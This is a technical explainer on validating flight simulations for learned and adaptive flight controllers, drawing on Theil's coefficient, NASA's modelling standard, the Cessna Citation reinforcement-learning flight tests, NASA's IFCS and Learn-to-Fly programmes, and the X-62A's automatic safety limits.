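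Using recorded control positions matters because feedback can hide errors in the model. Suppose engineers instead let the controller fly both the simulated and the real aircraft through the same roll. Both aircraft may follow the commanded bank angle closely, even if the real one needs 8 degrees of aileron and the simulated one needs 5. The real ailerons are then only about 60 percent as effective as the model predicts, but a plot of bank angle would hardly show it. Engineers who have only this kind of test should also compare the aileron positions.

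Replaying recorded controls in simulation is harder with an unstable aircraft, because small errors grow. If deviations double every second, a starting error of 0.1 degrees becomes 3.2 degrees after five seconds, even with a perfect model. Engineers therefore compare short segments and restart the simulation from measured values for each one.

### Residuals and Theil's coefficient

A residual is the difference between a predicted and a measured value. If the model is good, the residuals look like sensor noise. If they rise and fall with angle of attack, the model probably lacks a term.

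Residuals can also reveal delay. In *Health Monitoring via Neural Networks*, Uhlig, Selig and Neogi trained a neural network to predict the motion of a simulated aerobatic aircraft. The residuals spiked whenever a control surface moved, because the network did not fully capture the lag in the response. The researchers wanted to detect broken controls, so they removed much of the effect of lag by comparing each prediction with several recent measurements and keeping the smallest difference. Engineers checking a simulator for a learned controller need to see the spikes, because unmodelled lag can cause oscillation.

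Theil's inequality coefficient summarises the mismatch between two recordings in one number:

$$U = \frac{\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (x_i-\tilde x_i)^2}}{\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n x_i^2}+\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \tilde x_i^2}}$$

where $x_i$ are the simulated values and $\tilde x_i$ the measured ones. A value of 0 means perfect agreement and 1 is the worst possible. According to Dorobantu, Seiler and Balas, in *Validating Uncertain Aircraft Simulation Models Using Flight Test Data*, earlier work associates values below 0.25 with accurate aircraft models.

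A limit of 0.25 on $U$ is lenient for testing a controller. If the real response has the predicted shape but only 60 percent of the predicted size, $U$ is 0.4/1.6, or 0.25. For a steady oscillation that has the predicted size but lags the prediction by an angle $\varphi$, $U = \sin(\varphi/2)$, so a lag of 29 degrees also gives 0.25. In the illustrative control loop described earlier, a 0.1-second delay caused the same lag and removed almost half of the phase margin.

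The coefficient can also be misleading when a signal has a large constant part. If the simulation predicts a steady angle of attack of 10 degrees while the real angle swings between 8 and 12, $U$ is only 0.07, although the simulation missed the oscillation entirely. Subtracting 10 degrees from both signals raises $U$ to 1.

Dorobantu and colleagues replace the fixed limit with one calculated from the model's stated uncertainty. They simulate 1,000 flights with random errors and calculate $U$ between each one and the nominal simulation. The model passes if the real flight differs from the nominal simulation by no more than these simulated flights do. They tried this on a 1.5-kilogram drone, allowing errors of 25 percent in the direct effects of the aileron and rudder commands, along with random disturbances.

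The roll model passed, but the yaw-rate model failed even though the plotted curves looked similar. Dorobantu and colleagues suspected that the real air was more turbulent than the simulated air and suggested adding turbulence to the yaw axis. That may be right, but extra turbulence makes the test easier to pass and could hide a wrong yaw derivative. Repeating the flight in calm air would help distinguish between the two explanations. The attitude controller was also active in these flights, so feedback may have improved the agreement in roll.

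### Tolerances for training simulators

US aviation rules require the simulators in which airline pilots train to match flight recordings within tolerances that depend on the manoeuvre. After a quick pitch input, for example, a simulator must match the pitch angle within 1.5 degrees or the pitch rate within 2 degrees per second. The roll rate in a roll-response test must be within 10 percent or 2 degrees per second, and the stall speed within 3 knots.

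The tolerances are looser close to loss of control. Between the stall warning and the stall, the simulator must match pitch angle and angle of attack within 2 degrees, but its roll and yaw rates need only have the correct trend and magnitude. This is reasonable for training because a wing may drop differently each time the same aircraft stalls, and pilots mainly need to learn to recognise a stall and recover.

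A learned controller may be more sensitive to small errors than a pilot. The policy imagined earlier, which moves the elevator five degrees for each degree per second of pitch rate, would turn a permitted error of 2 degrees per second into 10 degrees of elevator. A simulator that qualifies for pilot training may therefore be unsuitable for clearing a policy for flight.

### Why gentle flight says little about departure

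In gentle flight, some errors that matter greatly in a departure have almost no effect. Suppose that the fighter used earlier to illustrate departure criteria flies at 4 degrees angle of attack, where its fin works well. Its weathervane derivative is +0.15, its roll derivative −0.05 and its inertia ratio 6. Its dynamic directional stability is then

$$C_{n_\beta,\text{dyn}} = 0.15\cos 4^\circ + 6(0.05)\sin 4^\circ = 0.171$$

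If the true roll derivative is −0.04, the result falls to 0.166, and the frequency of the sideslip oscillation changes by about 1 percent, which light turbulence could easily hide. At 30 degrees, the same error changed the prediction from stable to unstable.

The rolling motion would show this error more clearly, so a careful engineer might find it at an angle of attack of 4 degrees. But the derivatives change with angle of attack, so even an exact value at 4 degrees does not give the value at 30 degrees.

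Cunningham and colleagues estimated the effects of the controls from small manoeuvres, mostly well below the stall, and assumed that these effects continued through it. They attributed the rest of the measured forces and moments to angle of attack. If the elevator loses effectiveness in the stall, this method wrongly attributes the loss to angle of attack. The model can then match the measured stall but fail when a policy uses the elevator differently. The team planned to avoid this by moving the controls automatically throughout the stall and recovery.

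### Comparing the policy's flights with the data

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines the domain of validation as the region of inputs in which a model's responses compare favourably with reference data. Engineers can compare that region with the states a policy visits in simulation.

Suppose that flight measurements cover angles of attack from −2 to 14 degrees and sideslip of up to 8 degrees either way, and that the model agrees with them. A policy then flies 1,000 simulated flights of 60 seconds each and spends 4 percent of the total time outside this region. That sounds small, but it amounts to 2,400 seconds, and the time is not spread evenly:

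| Simulated flights | Number | Lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed inside the measured region | 850 | 0 |
| Left it for an average of 16 seconds | 150 | 12 |

The simulation predicts that 1.2 percent of flights lose control. In the simulated flights, 150 aircraft left the measured region, after which 12 lost control and 138 recovered. No aircraft lost control inside the region. The prediction that an aircraft leaves the region is fairly credible, because the model had data up to that moment, but the prediction of what happens next depends on extrapolation. The true rate could be anywhere from zero, if all 150 aircraft would really have recovered, to 15 percent, if none would have, and running more simulated flights would not narrow this range.

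Engineers could treat all 150 flights as failures, which is cautious but may reject a good policy. They could also restrict the policy's commands so that it stays within the range of the data, or collect measurements in the part outside that range that the policy visits most. They have to repeat the comparison whenever they retrain the policy.

Reporting a separate range for each variable also overstates what the data cover. An aircraft may have flown at a 14-degree angle of attack without sideslip, and with 8 degrees of sideslip at a low angle of attack, but never with both at once. Uhlig and colleagues plotted angle of attack against sideslip for their network's training data, which makes such gaps visible. Their data came from 6.6 minutes of simulated flight that included stalls and inverted flying.

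With more variables, measurements cannot cover every combination. Dividing angle of attack and sideslip into 8 intervals each, and three rotation rates and three control positions into 5 each, gives a million combinations. An hour of flight at 40 measurements per second gives 144,000 data points, which cover at most 14 percent of the combinations. Engineers therefore have to assume that some effects simply add together, and they should test that assumption most carefully where the airflow separates.

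### Getting data near loss of control

Small models can provide data beyond the stall without risking the main aircraft. In a free-flight wind-tunnel test, a powered model flies in the airstream while pilots control it remotely through a loose cable. In a vertical tunnel, a model can spin freely in rising air. A helicopter releases an unpowered drop model at altitude, where a remote pilot can deliberately make it depart from controlled flight. A parachute can then bring it down.

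NASA's AirSTAR programme used small remotely piloted jets, including the 5.5 percent scale airliner described earlier. In the setup Cunningham and colleagues describe, a safety pilot took off and landed while watching the aircraft directly. Between takeoff and landing, a research pilot flew from a ground station with a computer-generated view, while ground computers ran the experimental control laws and sent commands by radio. The safety pilot could take over at any time. The team could therefore plan deliberate stalls and simulated control failures that would be too dangerous in a full-size airliner.

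The aircraft had to stay within about 2,200 feet of the safety pilot, so each test had to be quick. The team simulated stalls to estimate how much height the aircraft would lose, then chose a starting altitude that left enough room to recover from an unexpected departure from controlled flight.

A small aircraft represents a large one only if its mass and inertia are scaled along with its shape. To keep the same balance between gravity and inertia, speeds and times must scale with $\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the scale factor. The 5.5 percent model therefore rotates about 4.3 times as fast as the airliner. A controller that updates 50 times a second on the airliner should update about 215 times a second on the model. A radio delay of 0.05 seconds on the model is equivalent to more than 0.2 seconds on the airliner, so it could cause an oscillation that the airliner would not have.

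A small model does not reproduce all of the full-size airflow. A 5.5 percent scale model flies at less than Mach 0.2 to represent an airliner at Mach 0.8, so it cannot reproduce shock waves. Cunningham and colleagues consider their aerodynamic results valid only below Mach 0.45. The model's low Reynolds number matters most around the stall, as it does in wind tunnels. Shah, Murphy and other NASA researchers confirmed this by comparing computed flows at three Reynolds numbers for a T-tailed airliner. Small models are therefore a better guide to whether a type of departure is possible than to the exact angle at which a full-size aircraft will depart.

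The simulation test at 80 knots used a commercially available model jet, a cheaper stand-in for the scaled airliner. The team built the jet's aerodynamic model entirely from flight data, including stalls, but had not yet tested the simulation's predictions near the stall. The simulation's success in the middle of the flight envelope therefore supports the method in ordinary flight but provides no evidence about departures from controlled flight. Levine (2026) reports in *NASA Uses Subscale Aircraft to Accelerate Flight Innovation* that NASA still flight-tests new ideas on small aircraft.

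### Rating the evidence and recording predictions

NASA's standard gives engineers a common way to report how far they have checked a model. It rates several factors from 0 to 4, including the quality of the data, the correctness of the software and the treatment of uncertainty. The ratings for validation are roughly as follows:

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | Insufficient evidence |
| 1 | The model's design suits the problem |
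| 2 | Some important results agree with measurements from a representative system |
| 3 | All important results agree with measurements on the real system in a representative environment, over much of its operating range |
| 4 | All results agree with measurements on the real system in its operating environment, over the whole range |

The standard also accepts comparison with a more detailed simulation that meets the same conditions. Without such a simulation, an airliner model checked only against a subscale aircraft reaches level 2 at most. A model checked thoroughly against the real aircraft, but only in gentle flight, does not reach level 4 for a study of departures, because the measurements do not cover the whole range.

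NASA's standard is compulsory only when a programme adopts it. It sets no minimum level, so a project can comply with a poorly validated model as long as it reports the weakness. If engineers use a model outside its permitted uses or tested range, the results must include a warning about which limit they exceeded, by how much and with what likely consequences. In the example, the warning would be that 150 of the policy's 1,000 flights left the measured region and that the failure rate could be anywhere from 0 to 15 percent.

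NASA advises setting the criteria for agreement before comparing the model with measurements, so that the results do not influence what counts as acceptable. Engineers who set the criteria afterwards can choose a favourable measure. If a bad model has a 20 percent chance of looking good on each of ten independent measures, it has an 89 percent chance of looking good on at least one.

A useful record lists the versions of the model and controller, the planned input, the predicted response and the error that would count as failure. For example, engineers might predict a peak roll rate of 40 degrees per second, give or take 5, after a 10-degree aileron step at a stated speed and angle of attack. If the aircraft reaches only 30, the model has failed the test, and they should find out why before they engage the learned controller. After using that flight to correct the model, they need to test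 the correction on a different manoeuvre.

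## From desktop simulation to hardware to flight: a learning controller on a Cessna Citation

Predicting a peak roll rate before a flight assumes that the controller will be the same in the air as it was in simulation, which is not true of a controller that learns in flight. DLR, the German Aerospace Center, and Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) flew such a controller on a Cessna Citation II, a small twin-engine jet, in 2022 and 2023. The controller began each trial with no aerodynamic model and no earlier training. *Flight Testing Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* (Konatala, Milz and colleagues, 2024) describes the algorithm and explains its failures. *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team tested it before flight.

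### How the controller learns

The controller runs the inner loop, using the elevator to follow pitch-rate commands and the ailerons and rudder to follow roll-rate commands. Software generated the commands in these tests, and the controller handled only one axis at a time.

Its first task is to estimate a local model of the aircraft:

$$\Delta X_{t+1} = F_t\,\Delta X_t + G_t\,\Delta\delta_t$$

Here $X$ contains the aircraft's motion and the commanded motion, $\delta$ is the position of the control surface, and $\Delta$ means the change since the previous step. $F$ describes how the motion continues by itself. $G$ is the control effectiveness, the change in motion for a given movement of the surface. Because the model uses only changes, a constant sensor error cancels.

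Recursive least squares fits this model continuously. At every step, the algorithm predicts the next change, compares it with the measured one and corrects $F$ and $G$ according to the error. A forgetting factor makes old data count for less. For pitch the factor was 0.99593, and the algorithm ran 1,000 times a second, so its memory was roughly

$$\frac{1}{1-0.99593} \approx 246 \text{ steps},$$

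or a quarter of a second. A short memory lets the model follow a sudden change in the aircraft, but it leaves few data to average out noise.

The second task is to learn how costly each state of the aircraft is. The cost of one step is $c_t = Q\,e_t^2 + R\,\delta_t^2$, where $e_t$ is the error in pitch rate and $Q$ and $R$ are weights (50 and 1 for pitch). The total expected cost from a state onwards is

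$$V(X_t) = X_t^{\mathsf T} P X_t = c_t + \gamma V(X_{t+1})$$

The algorithm fits the matrix $P$ to flight data so that this equation holds as closely as possible. The discount factor $\gamma$ was 0.4, so a cost five steps ahead counts for about 1 percent of its full value.

The controller then chooses the surface movement with the lowest expected cost:

$$\Delta\delta_t = -\left(R + \gamma G^{\mathsf T} P G\right)^{-1}\left[R\,\delta_{t-1} + \gamma G^{\mathsf T} P\,(X_t + F\,\Delta X_t)\right]$$

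If the estimate of $G$ has the wrong sign, the part of the command that responds to the aircraft's motion reverses. A simpler controller shows how serious this is. Suppose that it tries to remove the whole error $e$ in one step, that the true effectiveness is $g$ and that its estimate is $\hat g$. The remaining error is

$$e_{\text{new}} = \left(1 - \frac{g}{\hat g}\right)e$$

If the estimate is twice the true value, each step halves the error. If it is half the true value, the error changes sign at every step without shrinking. If it has the right size but the wrong sign, the error doubles at every step.

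The team tried two ways of scheduling the learning. In sequential learning, the controller learned the model and froze it, learned $P$ and froze it, and only then followed new commands. In the first successful pitch trial, these phases lasted 20, 40 and 40 seconds. In continuous learning, the aircraft still flew without feedback for the first 20 to 25 seconds while the algorithm built its first model, but after that the controller learned the model, learned $P$ and followed commands at the same time.

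After each trial, the team erased everything the controller had learned. Each trial therefore produced a new controller, so a successful trial did not show that the next would be safe. The simulation had to predict whether the controller would learn a safe control law in the time available, with real sensors and in real atmospheric conditions.

### Four stages before flight

The plan had four stages, each with more of the real system in place.

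| Stage | Aircraft | Controller | Faults it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in the loop | Simulated on a desktop computer | Original design in Simulink, a graphical programming tool | Poor tuning, slow or unstable learning |
| Software in the loop | Simulated on a desktop computer | C code generated from the design | Errors in the translation to code |
| Hardware in the loop | Simulated in real time | C code on the flight computer | Missed deadlines, faulty interfaces |
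| Ground test | Real and parked | C code on the flight computer | Crossed wires, reversed signs, jolts when the controller engages |

The controller was hard to run in real time because the flight computer ran at 1,000 steps a second, which left one millisecond for each. Learning $P$ requires large matrix calculations, so the team did this only 20 times a second.

The team could not carry out the planned hardware-in-the-loop stage because the aircraft model was not available in a form that would connect to the flight computer's software. No test before flight therefore combined the real computer with an aircraft that responded to its commands. The ground tests did check that the computer could handle the workload.

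*Flight Testing Advanced Control Functions on a Passenger Aircraft* (Weiser, Milz and colleagues) describes the ground tests that DLR uses for all experimental controllers on this jet. Engineers first engage the controller and check that the surfaces don't jump. Next, they move the angle-of-attack and sideslip vanes by hand and check that the surfaces move in the right direction. Finally, they hold a stick input. The parked aircraft does not respond, so the controller keeps adding to its command until the surface reaches its limit. The engineers then reverse the stick to see whether the controller recovers promptly from saturation. The final version of the software must pass all these tests before it flies.

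A ground test can find a reversed wire, but it could not check the sign of $G$, the most important sign in this controller. The controller learns that sign from how the aircraft responds to its control surfaces, and a parked aircraft does not pitch when the elevator moves. Konatala and colleagues point out that learning this relationship from data also lets the controller tolerate a sensor signal with the wrong sign.

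### What the desktop simulations covered

The simulation modeled the Citation in six degrees of freedom and included the effects of flaps and landing gear. The team's predecessors had used flight data to adapt its aerodynamic tables to the real aircraft.

The team had two models of the actuators. In the simple one, a first-order lag with limits, the surface always reached the commanded position. The detailed one included the air loads on the surface, the control cables, the weights and springs, the servo motors and the actual fly-by-wire software. These details matter on the Citation because its experimental system moves the cables with the autopilot's servos, which have limited power. They matter even more for this controller because it learns $G$ from measured surface movements and adds each new command to the last measured position.

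The aircraft simulations covered speeds of 85, 95 and 105 metres per second at an altitude of 2,000 metres. Tracking was worse at low speed, so the team made the weight $Q$ depend on dynamic pressure, which made the errors smaller and more even. The team also changed the learning settings $\gamma$ and $Q$ by 10 percent and the forgetting factor by 1 percent. Cutting the forgetting factor by 1 percent shortens the memory from 246 steps to about 71. Performance changed smoothly in all these tests.

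To test the effect of model errors, Konatala and colleagues varied the simulated aircraft within these ranges:

| Quantity | Pitch tests | Roll tests |
|---|---|---|
| Surface deflection | ±3% | ±3% |
| Centre of gravity | ±5 cm fore and aft | ±3 cm sideways |
| Moments of inertia | ±5% | ±10% in roll, ±8% in yaw |
| Effects of rotation rates | ±10% | ±10% |
| Control effectiveness | ±10% | ±10% |

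A genetic algorithm searched for the combination with the largest tracking error by repeatedly mixing and altering the worst cases found so far. The team then retuned the controller for that aircraft. They describe random sampling as a possible final step but give no failure rate from it.

These ranges would be a reasonable test for a fixed control law, but they are rather easy for a controller that learns its own model. If the elevator is 10 percent weaker, the controller's estimate of $G$ is just 10 percent smaller. Estimating $G$ at all from imperfect measurements is a harder test.

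Measurements of rotation rates arrived about 15 milliseconds late, those of angle of attack and sideslip about 100 milliseconds late, and those of airspeed about 300. The 85-millisecond difference between the pitch-rate and angle-of-attack delays is a third of the algorithm's memory. The surface-position sensor supplied 100 readings a second, while the algorithm updated 1,000 times a second. Without smoothing, nine out of ten updates would register no surface movement and the tenth would register all of it. The team filtered the measurements, including the surface positions.

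Konatala and colleagues report desktop tests with sensor noise, bias and delay, but do not give the magnitudes. They also write that the lack of accurate sensor models made it hard to check how sensitive the algorithm was.

The team checked 11 of its 15 specifications. The other four covered turbulence and wind, engine failure, handling qualities for a pilot, and details of the response such as overshoot and steady-state error. Omitting turbulence is more serious for a learning controller than for a fixed one. A gust changes the aircraft's motion independently of the control surfaces, and the algorithm may attribute that change to whatever the surfaces were doing at the time. Engine failure was part of the reason for building the controller, which the team hopes will one day help crews recover from faults.

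### The flights of November 2022 and August 2023

The first two campaigns comprised 21 trials. Konatala and colleagues mark 16 of them as meeting the specifications and five as failing.

| Campaign | Learning | Axis | Trials | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Sequential | Pitch | 6 | 2 |
| November 2022 | Sequential | Roll | 2 | 2 |
| August 2023 | Sequential | Pitch | 1 | 0 |
| August 2023 | Sequential | Roll | 1 | 1 |
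| August 2023 | Continuous | Pitch | 3 | 0 |
| August 2023 | Continuous | Roll | 8 | 0 |

The pass/fail marks involve some judgement. Two pitch trials with an "oscillatory response" passed, while a roll trial with an oscillatory response and large errors in the learned model failed.

Unusual flight conditions do not explain the failures. Assuming a standard atmosphere, the dynamic pressure in every trial was within the range covered by the simulations at 85 to 105 metres per second. The aircraft carried safety pilots, and an engineer could monitor the controller's data live and intervene.

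In the two failed pitch trials, the elements of $G$ had the wrong sign when the controller froze its model. The controller first moved the elevator in the wrong direction, and an abnormal elevator command took the aircraft out of its normal flight condition. The faulty model also corrupted the matrix $P$, which should assign a positive penalty to every error but no longer did, so the controller could treat some errors as desirable.

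Konatala and colleagues suspected sensor noise and delay, including in the measured surface positions, but had not established the exact cause. The worst-case search could not have found this failure by changing the simulated aircraft, because it never varied the elevator's effectiveness by more than 10 percent. The elevator worked normally, but the controller's estimate of its effectiveness was off by more than 100 percent.

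Comparing predicted with measured motion may not reveal such an error either. If the elevator produces a pitch acceleration of 10 degrees per second squared, the pitch rate changes by only 0.01 degrees per second in one millisecond, so a prediction for the next step will look accurate even with the wrong sign in $G$. The team displayed this comparison during the flights to warn of a failing model. They suggest monitoring $P$ in a similar way, which would have given a more direct warning in these two trials.

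The roll failures had a simpler explanation. To learn the model, the controller moved the ailerons in a 3-2-1-1 sequence, deflecting them in alternating directions for 3, 2, 1 and 1 units of time. Ailerons set the roll rate, so the bank angle keeps changing while they are deflected. If one unit of time produces 5 degrees of bank, the angle goes from 0 to 15 degrees, then to 5, 10 and 5, leaving the aircraft banked. The Citation is also slightly unstable in roll, so without correction it slowly leaves level flight. By the time the controller took over, the error was too large. Even a perfectly trained version would not have levelled the wings, because it followed roll-rate commands and had no target for bank angle.

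An ordinary rigid-body simulation can show this drift, so engineers could probably have predicted the roll failures before flight. The papers do not explain why the desktop tests gave no warning.

For the August 2023 trials, the team shortened the learning phases and replaced the aileron sequence with doublets, which are equal movements in both directions that return the aircraft to its original bank. In the first roll trial, the aircraft stayed level while the controller learned a good model, but the controller then froze $P$ before $P$ had converged, and the aircraft drifted from level flight again. The team switched to continuous learning, and the remaining 11 trials all succeeded.

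The evidence that this change helped is strong for roll. All three sequential roll trials failed and all eight continuous ones succeeded. If the type of learning made no difference, the chance of all three failures falling on the sequential trials would be 1 in 165.

The evidence of improvement is much weaker for pitch. Two of seven sequential trials had failed, so even without any improvement, three successes in a row would have a probability of about 36 percent. The estimates of $G$ still varied widely in August, but the controller flew the aircraft. Continuous learning can correct a bad estimate during a trial, whereas sequential learning keeps it for the rest of the trial.

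Konatala and colleagues suggest running the model estimation at a lower rate or penalising estimates with the wrong sign. A penalty would probably have prevented the pitch failures, but it would also make the controller slow to recognise a real control reversal, such as the roll reversal some fighters have at high angle of attack.

### Changing the aircraft during learning

To change the aircraft's aerodynamics safely, the pilots set the flaps and landing gear before each trial in August. The controller followed roll commands with the landing gear down, with 15 degrees of flap and, less smoothly, with 40 degrees.

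In December 2023, the team flew 15 more roll trials, and in six of them the pilots changed the aircraft's configuration while the controller was learning. In one trial they lowered and raised the landing gear, and in three they extended the flaps to 15 degrees and retracted them. None of these four trials failed. In the other two, the pilots extended the flaps further, to 40 degrees, and retracted them, and both trials failed.

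Konatala and colleagues give no cause for these two failures. The aircraft was flyable when the pilots set 40 degrees of flap in advance, although the response oscillated slightly, so the problem seems to have been changing the flaps during learning. The simulated aircraft might have helped to investigate this, since its tables include the effects of flaps. The paper counts adaptation to different configurations as a validated specification, but the results support this only for the landing gear and 15 degrees of flap.

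The same paper compares continuous learning in desktop simulation, generated code and flight, and finds similar responses. This is good evidence that the simulation can reproduce successful learning. Reproducing the two pitch failures would be a harder test, and the papers report no simulation in which the signs came out wrong.

### Simulating the learning itself

To predict such failures, engineers need to simulate the whole learning process many times, with different noise, delays, gusts and starting conditions. They should record what the controller has learned as well as how closely the aircraft follows its commands. For the Citation, useful measures would be the share of runs in which $G$ has the wrong sign, the share in which $P$ assigns a negative cost to some error, and the bank angle at the end of each phase.

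This would not have required much computing. If the true chance of an inverted model in sequential pitch learning was about two in seven, ten realistic simulations would have had a 97 percent chance of producing at least one. The sensor models were probably the limiting factor, since even a million runs with unrealistically clean measurements might all have succeeded.

Engineers who lack sensor models can use recorded flight data instead. A pilot or a conventional controller flies the planned inputs while the aircraft records its sensor readings, and engineers then run the learning algorithm on the recordings. These contain real noise and delays, and each can be used for many tests with different starting points. The Citation team did something similar in its preliminary trials, when it ran only the model-learning part and analysed the results after landing. But if two runs in seven fail,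 a single run still has a 71 percent chance of showing no problem.

The controller's commands affect the data it learns from next, but a recording cannot change in response to those commands. To test this feedback, engineers need a simulation in which learning and control run together.

### Two earlier NASA programmes

NASA had already flown learning controllers, including its Intelligent Flight Control System, which added a neural network to the control law of the modified F-15 described earlier. In simulation, Gupta and colleagues predicted that a damaged aircraft with a fully trained network would respond to pitch commands more slowly than a healthy one, with a natural frequency of 2.0 instead of 2.9 radians per second and a delay of 0.026 instead of 0.005 seconds. They found no sign that the network would change how the aircraft responded to the pilot after a failure. The confidence interval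 they calculated for the network's output widened when a canard failed and narrowed again as the network learned.

According to *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, the network learned in real time during flights in 2006, while the flight control system imitated failures. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, describe flights with a simulated failure of a stabilator, one of the two moving tail surfaces. When one stabilator jams, a pitch command produces only half the expected pitching moment. The simulations by Gupta and colleagues covered only pitch, so they could not have predicted the occasional pilot-induced roll oscillations that Emami and colleagues report. Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*,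 describes flights in which NASA deliberately reduced the F-15's pitch stability. Adaptation improved the stability margins in those flights.

NASA's later Learn-to-Fly project was closer to the Citation work, because its controllers also built an aerodynamic model in flight. *Learn to Fly Test Setup and Concept of Operations* lists one powered model aircraft and four gliders. *Online Control Design for Learn-to-Fly*, by Snyder, Bacon and colleagues, describes a fault that simulation caught before flight. The modelling software and the controller each worked well alone, but when they ran together on a simulated glider, one or more control surfaces sometimes buzzed at high frequency. Some estimates of control effectiveness were wrong by 30 to 50 percent. Part of the difficulty was that good control suppressed the small test movements the modelling software was supposed to learn from. The buzz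 disappeared after the team changed which terms the model could include.

The powered aircraft then flew successfully, even when the team made it so unstable in pitch that a pilot on the ground could barely control it. The learning controller began with a model of a different aircraft and settled after a few large oscillations. A simpler controller failed unexpectedly. It took its gains from the model, which stopped updating when the team switched off the modelling software. The controller once took over at half the intended speed, where control surfaces are weak and the gains have to be high. The automatic throttle then accelerated the aircraft, but the gains stayed high, and the aircraft began an unstable roll oscillation that lasted until the pilot took control. Snyder and colleagues write that their limited testing had not included a handover so far from the intended speed. A simulation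 started at the lower speed could have shown this failure.

The gliders did worse. A tethered balloon released them at very low airspeed and an angle of attack well beyond 90 degrees, conditions in which the team did not expect the initial model to be accurate. On the first flight, the controller immediately commanded the nose up, and the moving tail struck the balloon's support structure and stopped working. The second glider cleared the balloon and began to recover, but it had to turn almost at once to stay within the test range, and it dropped into a stalled spiral. A faulty altimeter then switched the controller to its landing mode, which assumes that the aircraft is not stalled. In that mode, the controller commanded the nose up, which kept the wing stalled until the glider hit the ground.

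## Automatic limits in flight: learned agents on the X-62A

The Learn-to-Fly gliders met their hardest conditions in the first seconds of flight. Test teams normally start with mild conditions, compare each result with the prediction, and move to a harder test only if the two agree. They can also use a system that automatically disengages a learned controller, in case it does something nobody predicted. The US Air Force Test Pilot School combines these precautions on the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 also known as VISTA.

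### Building up to demanding conditions

A test point is one planned manoeuvre at one flight condition. Suppose a team plans a series of turns at increasing load factors and has predicted the highest angle of attack in each. The figures here are invented.

| Load factor | Predicted angle of attack | Measured | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 g | 5.0° | 5.1° | 0.1° |
| 3 g | 7.5° | 7.9° | 0.4° |
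| 4 g | 10.0° | 11.2° | 1.2° |
| 5 g | 12.5° | Not yet flown | |

An error of 1.2 degrees is harmless at 4 g, but the error has at least tripled at each step. If it tripled again, the aircraft would reach about 16 degrees at 5 g. The team should find the cause before flying that point, even though the 1.2-degree error would be within a fixed tolerance of 2 degrees.

This method works when prediction errors grow gradually. It gives little warning of an abrupt effect such as wing drop, where one test point can match the prediction and the next can be far off. Smaller steps reduce the risk but require more flights.

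Learned agents cause a further difficulty because they choose their own manoeuvres in a simulated fight, whereas a test pilot flies a 2 g turn when the plan calls for one. The team can give an agent an easier situation, such as a distant opponent, but the agent may still respond with a violent command.

The other aircraft can also become more realistic in stages. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyses the hazards of a hypothetical test in which a neural network joins another aircraft in formation. The leader could be a computer simulation, a person in a ground simulator or a real aircraft. The team planned to test the collision-avoidance system with both the network and a scripted controller. If the system failed with the script too, the network could not be the only cause.

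### What the agents command

In Air Combat Evolution, a programme run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, the agents controlled the stick, rudder and throttle, according to Search. A pilot has the same controls, but on an F-16 they only send requests to the flight control system, which determines how the control surfaces move. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a neural network instead flies a simulated X-62A by commanding throttle, roll rate and load factor. Neither interface lets the agent move a control surface directly.

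The X-62A has two conventional control systems that can turn such requests into surface movements. Thurling and Landers (2001), in *VISTA*, describe how they work together. During an experiment, a variable stability system calculates the surface movements and can make the jet respond like another aircraft. Its commands go to the F-16's flight control computer, which contains automatic monitors and the normal F-16 control law. When the pilot or a monitor disengages the experiment, the normal law takes over.

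The aircraft kept this arrangement when it received new computers and software before the AI flights. Calspan's *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight* (2022) describes the updated variable stability software as running alongside the original flight control computer. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, the variable stability system made the X-62A respond like an ordinary F-16 for the AI flights of December 2022.

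Engineers can also test a controller for an aircraft that does not exist yet by using the variable stability system to make the X-62A imitate it. Thurling and Landers describe a check done beforehand, in which the manufacturer supplies the responses it expects to small, moderate and large control inputs, the X-62A flies the same inputs, and both sides compare the curves. The flight involves real air, sensors and delays, but the imitated response comes from the manufacturer's aerodynamic model. If that model lacks a wing drop, the imitation will lack it too.

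### How the safety trips work

The X-62A's system of more than 200 limits was first shown to work in the late 1990s, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft nears a limit, the system automatically disengages the experimental controller (a safety trip) and stabilises the aircraft before the safety pilot takes over. The pilot can also disengage the controller at any time.

Hobbs and colleagues list examples of what the system may monitor:

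- angle of attack and sideslip
- vertical and sideways load factor
- airspeed, roll angle, roll rate and yaw angle
- the position and speed of the control surfaces, and the structural loads on them

These limits allow a smaller flight envelope than that of an ordinary F-16, which can pull 9 g. In 2001, according to Thurling and Landers, the experimental system could operate up to an angle of attack of 16 degrees and between −2.44 and +6.8 g.

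The gap is necessary because the aircraft keeps moving after a trip. Suppose that the angle of attack is rising at 20 degrees per second when it reaches 16 degrees. If the normal control law needs 0.1 seconds to take effect and then slows the rise by 60 degrees per second every second, the angle increases by another

$$20 \times 0.1 + \frac{20^2}{2 \times 60} = 5.3^\circ$$

and peaks at about 21 degrees. At 40 degrees per second, the same calculation gives an overshoot of 17 degrees and a peak of 33. A limit on the angle alone would therefore give poor protection against an agent that pitches up very fast. Limits on how fast the control surfaces move help, because they can trip before the rotation has built up.

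Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially" and then slowly improve, which is how an overshoot would feel from the cockpit.

### Why the tests were low risk

With safety trips, a team has to predict whether the normal control law and a pilot can recover the aircraft from any state in which a trip may occur, instead of whether a particular agent will ever lose control. The recovery prediction does not depend on how the agent works, so it remains valid when engineers load a different agent, as long as the limits stay the same. Long experience with this aircraft and its safety system also supports it.

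Gray said that every AI test point flown so far had counted as "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal flying in an F-16. In *The AI Test Force*, Prince quotes Colonel James Valpiani, the school's commandant at the time, as saying that the aircraft can test very immature software without really endangering itself or its crew. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said that engineers could change an agent after a flight and fly it again within hours.

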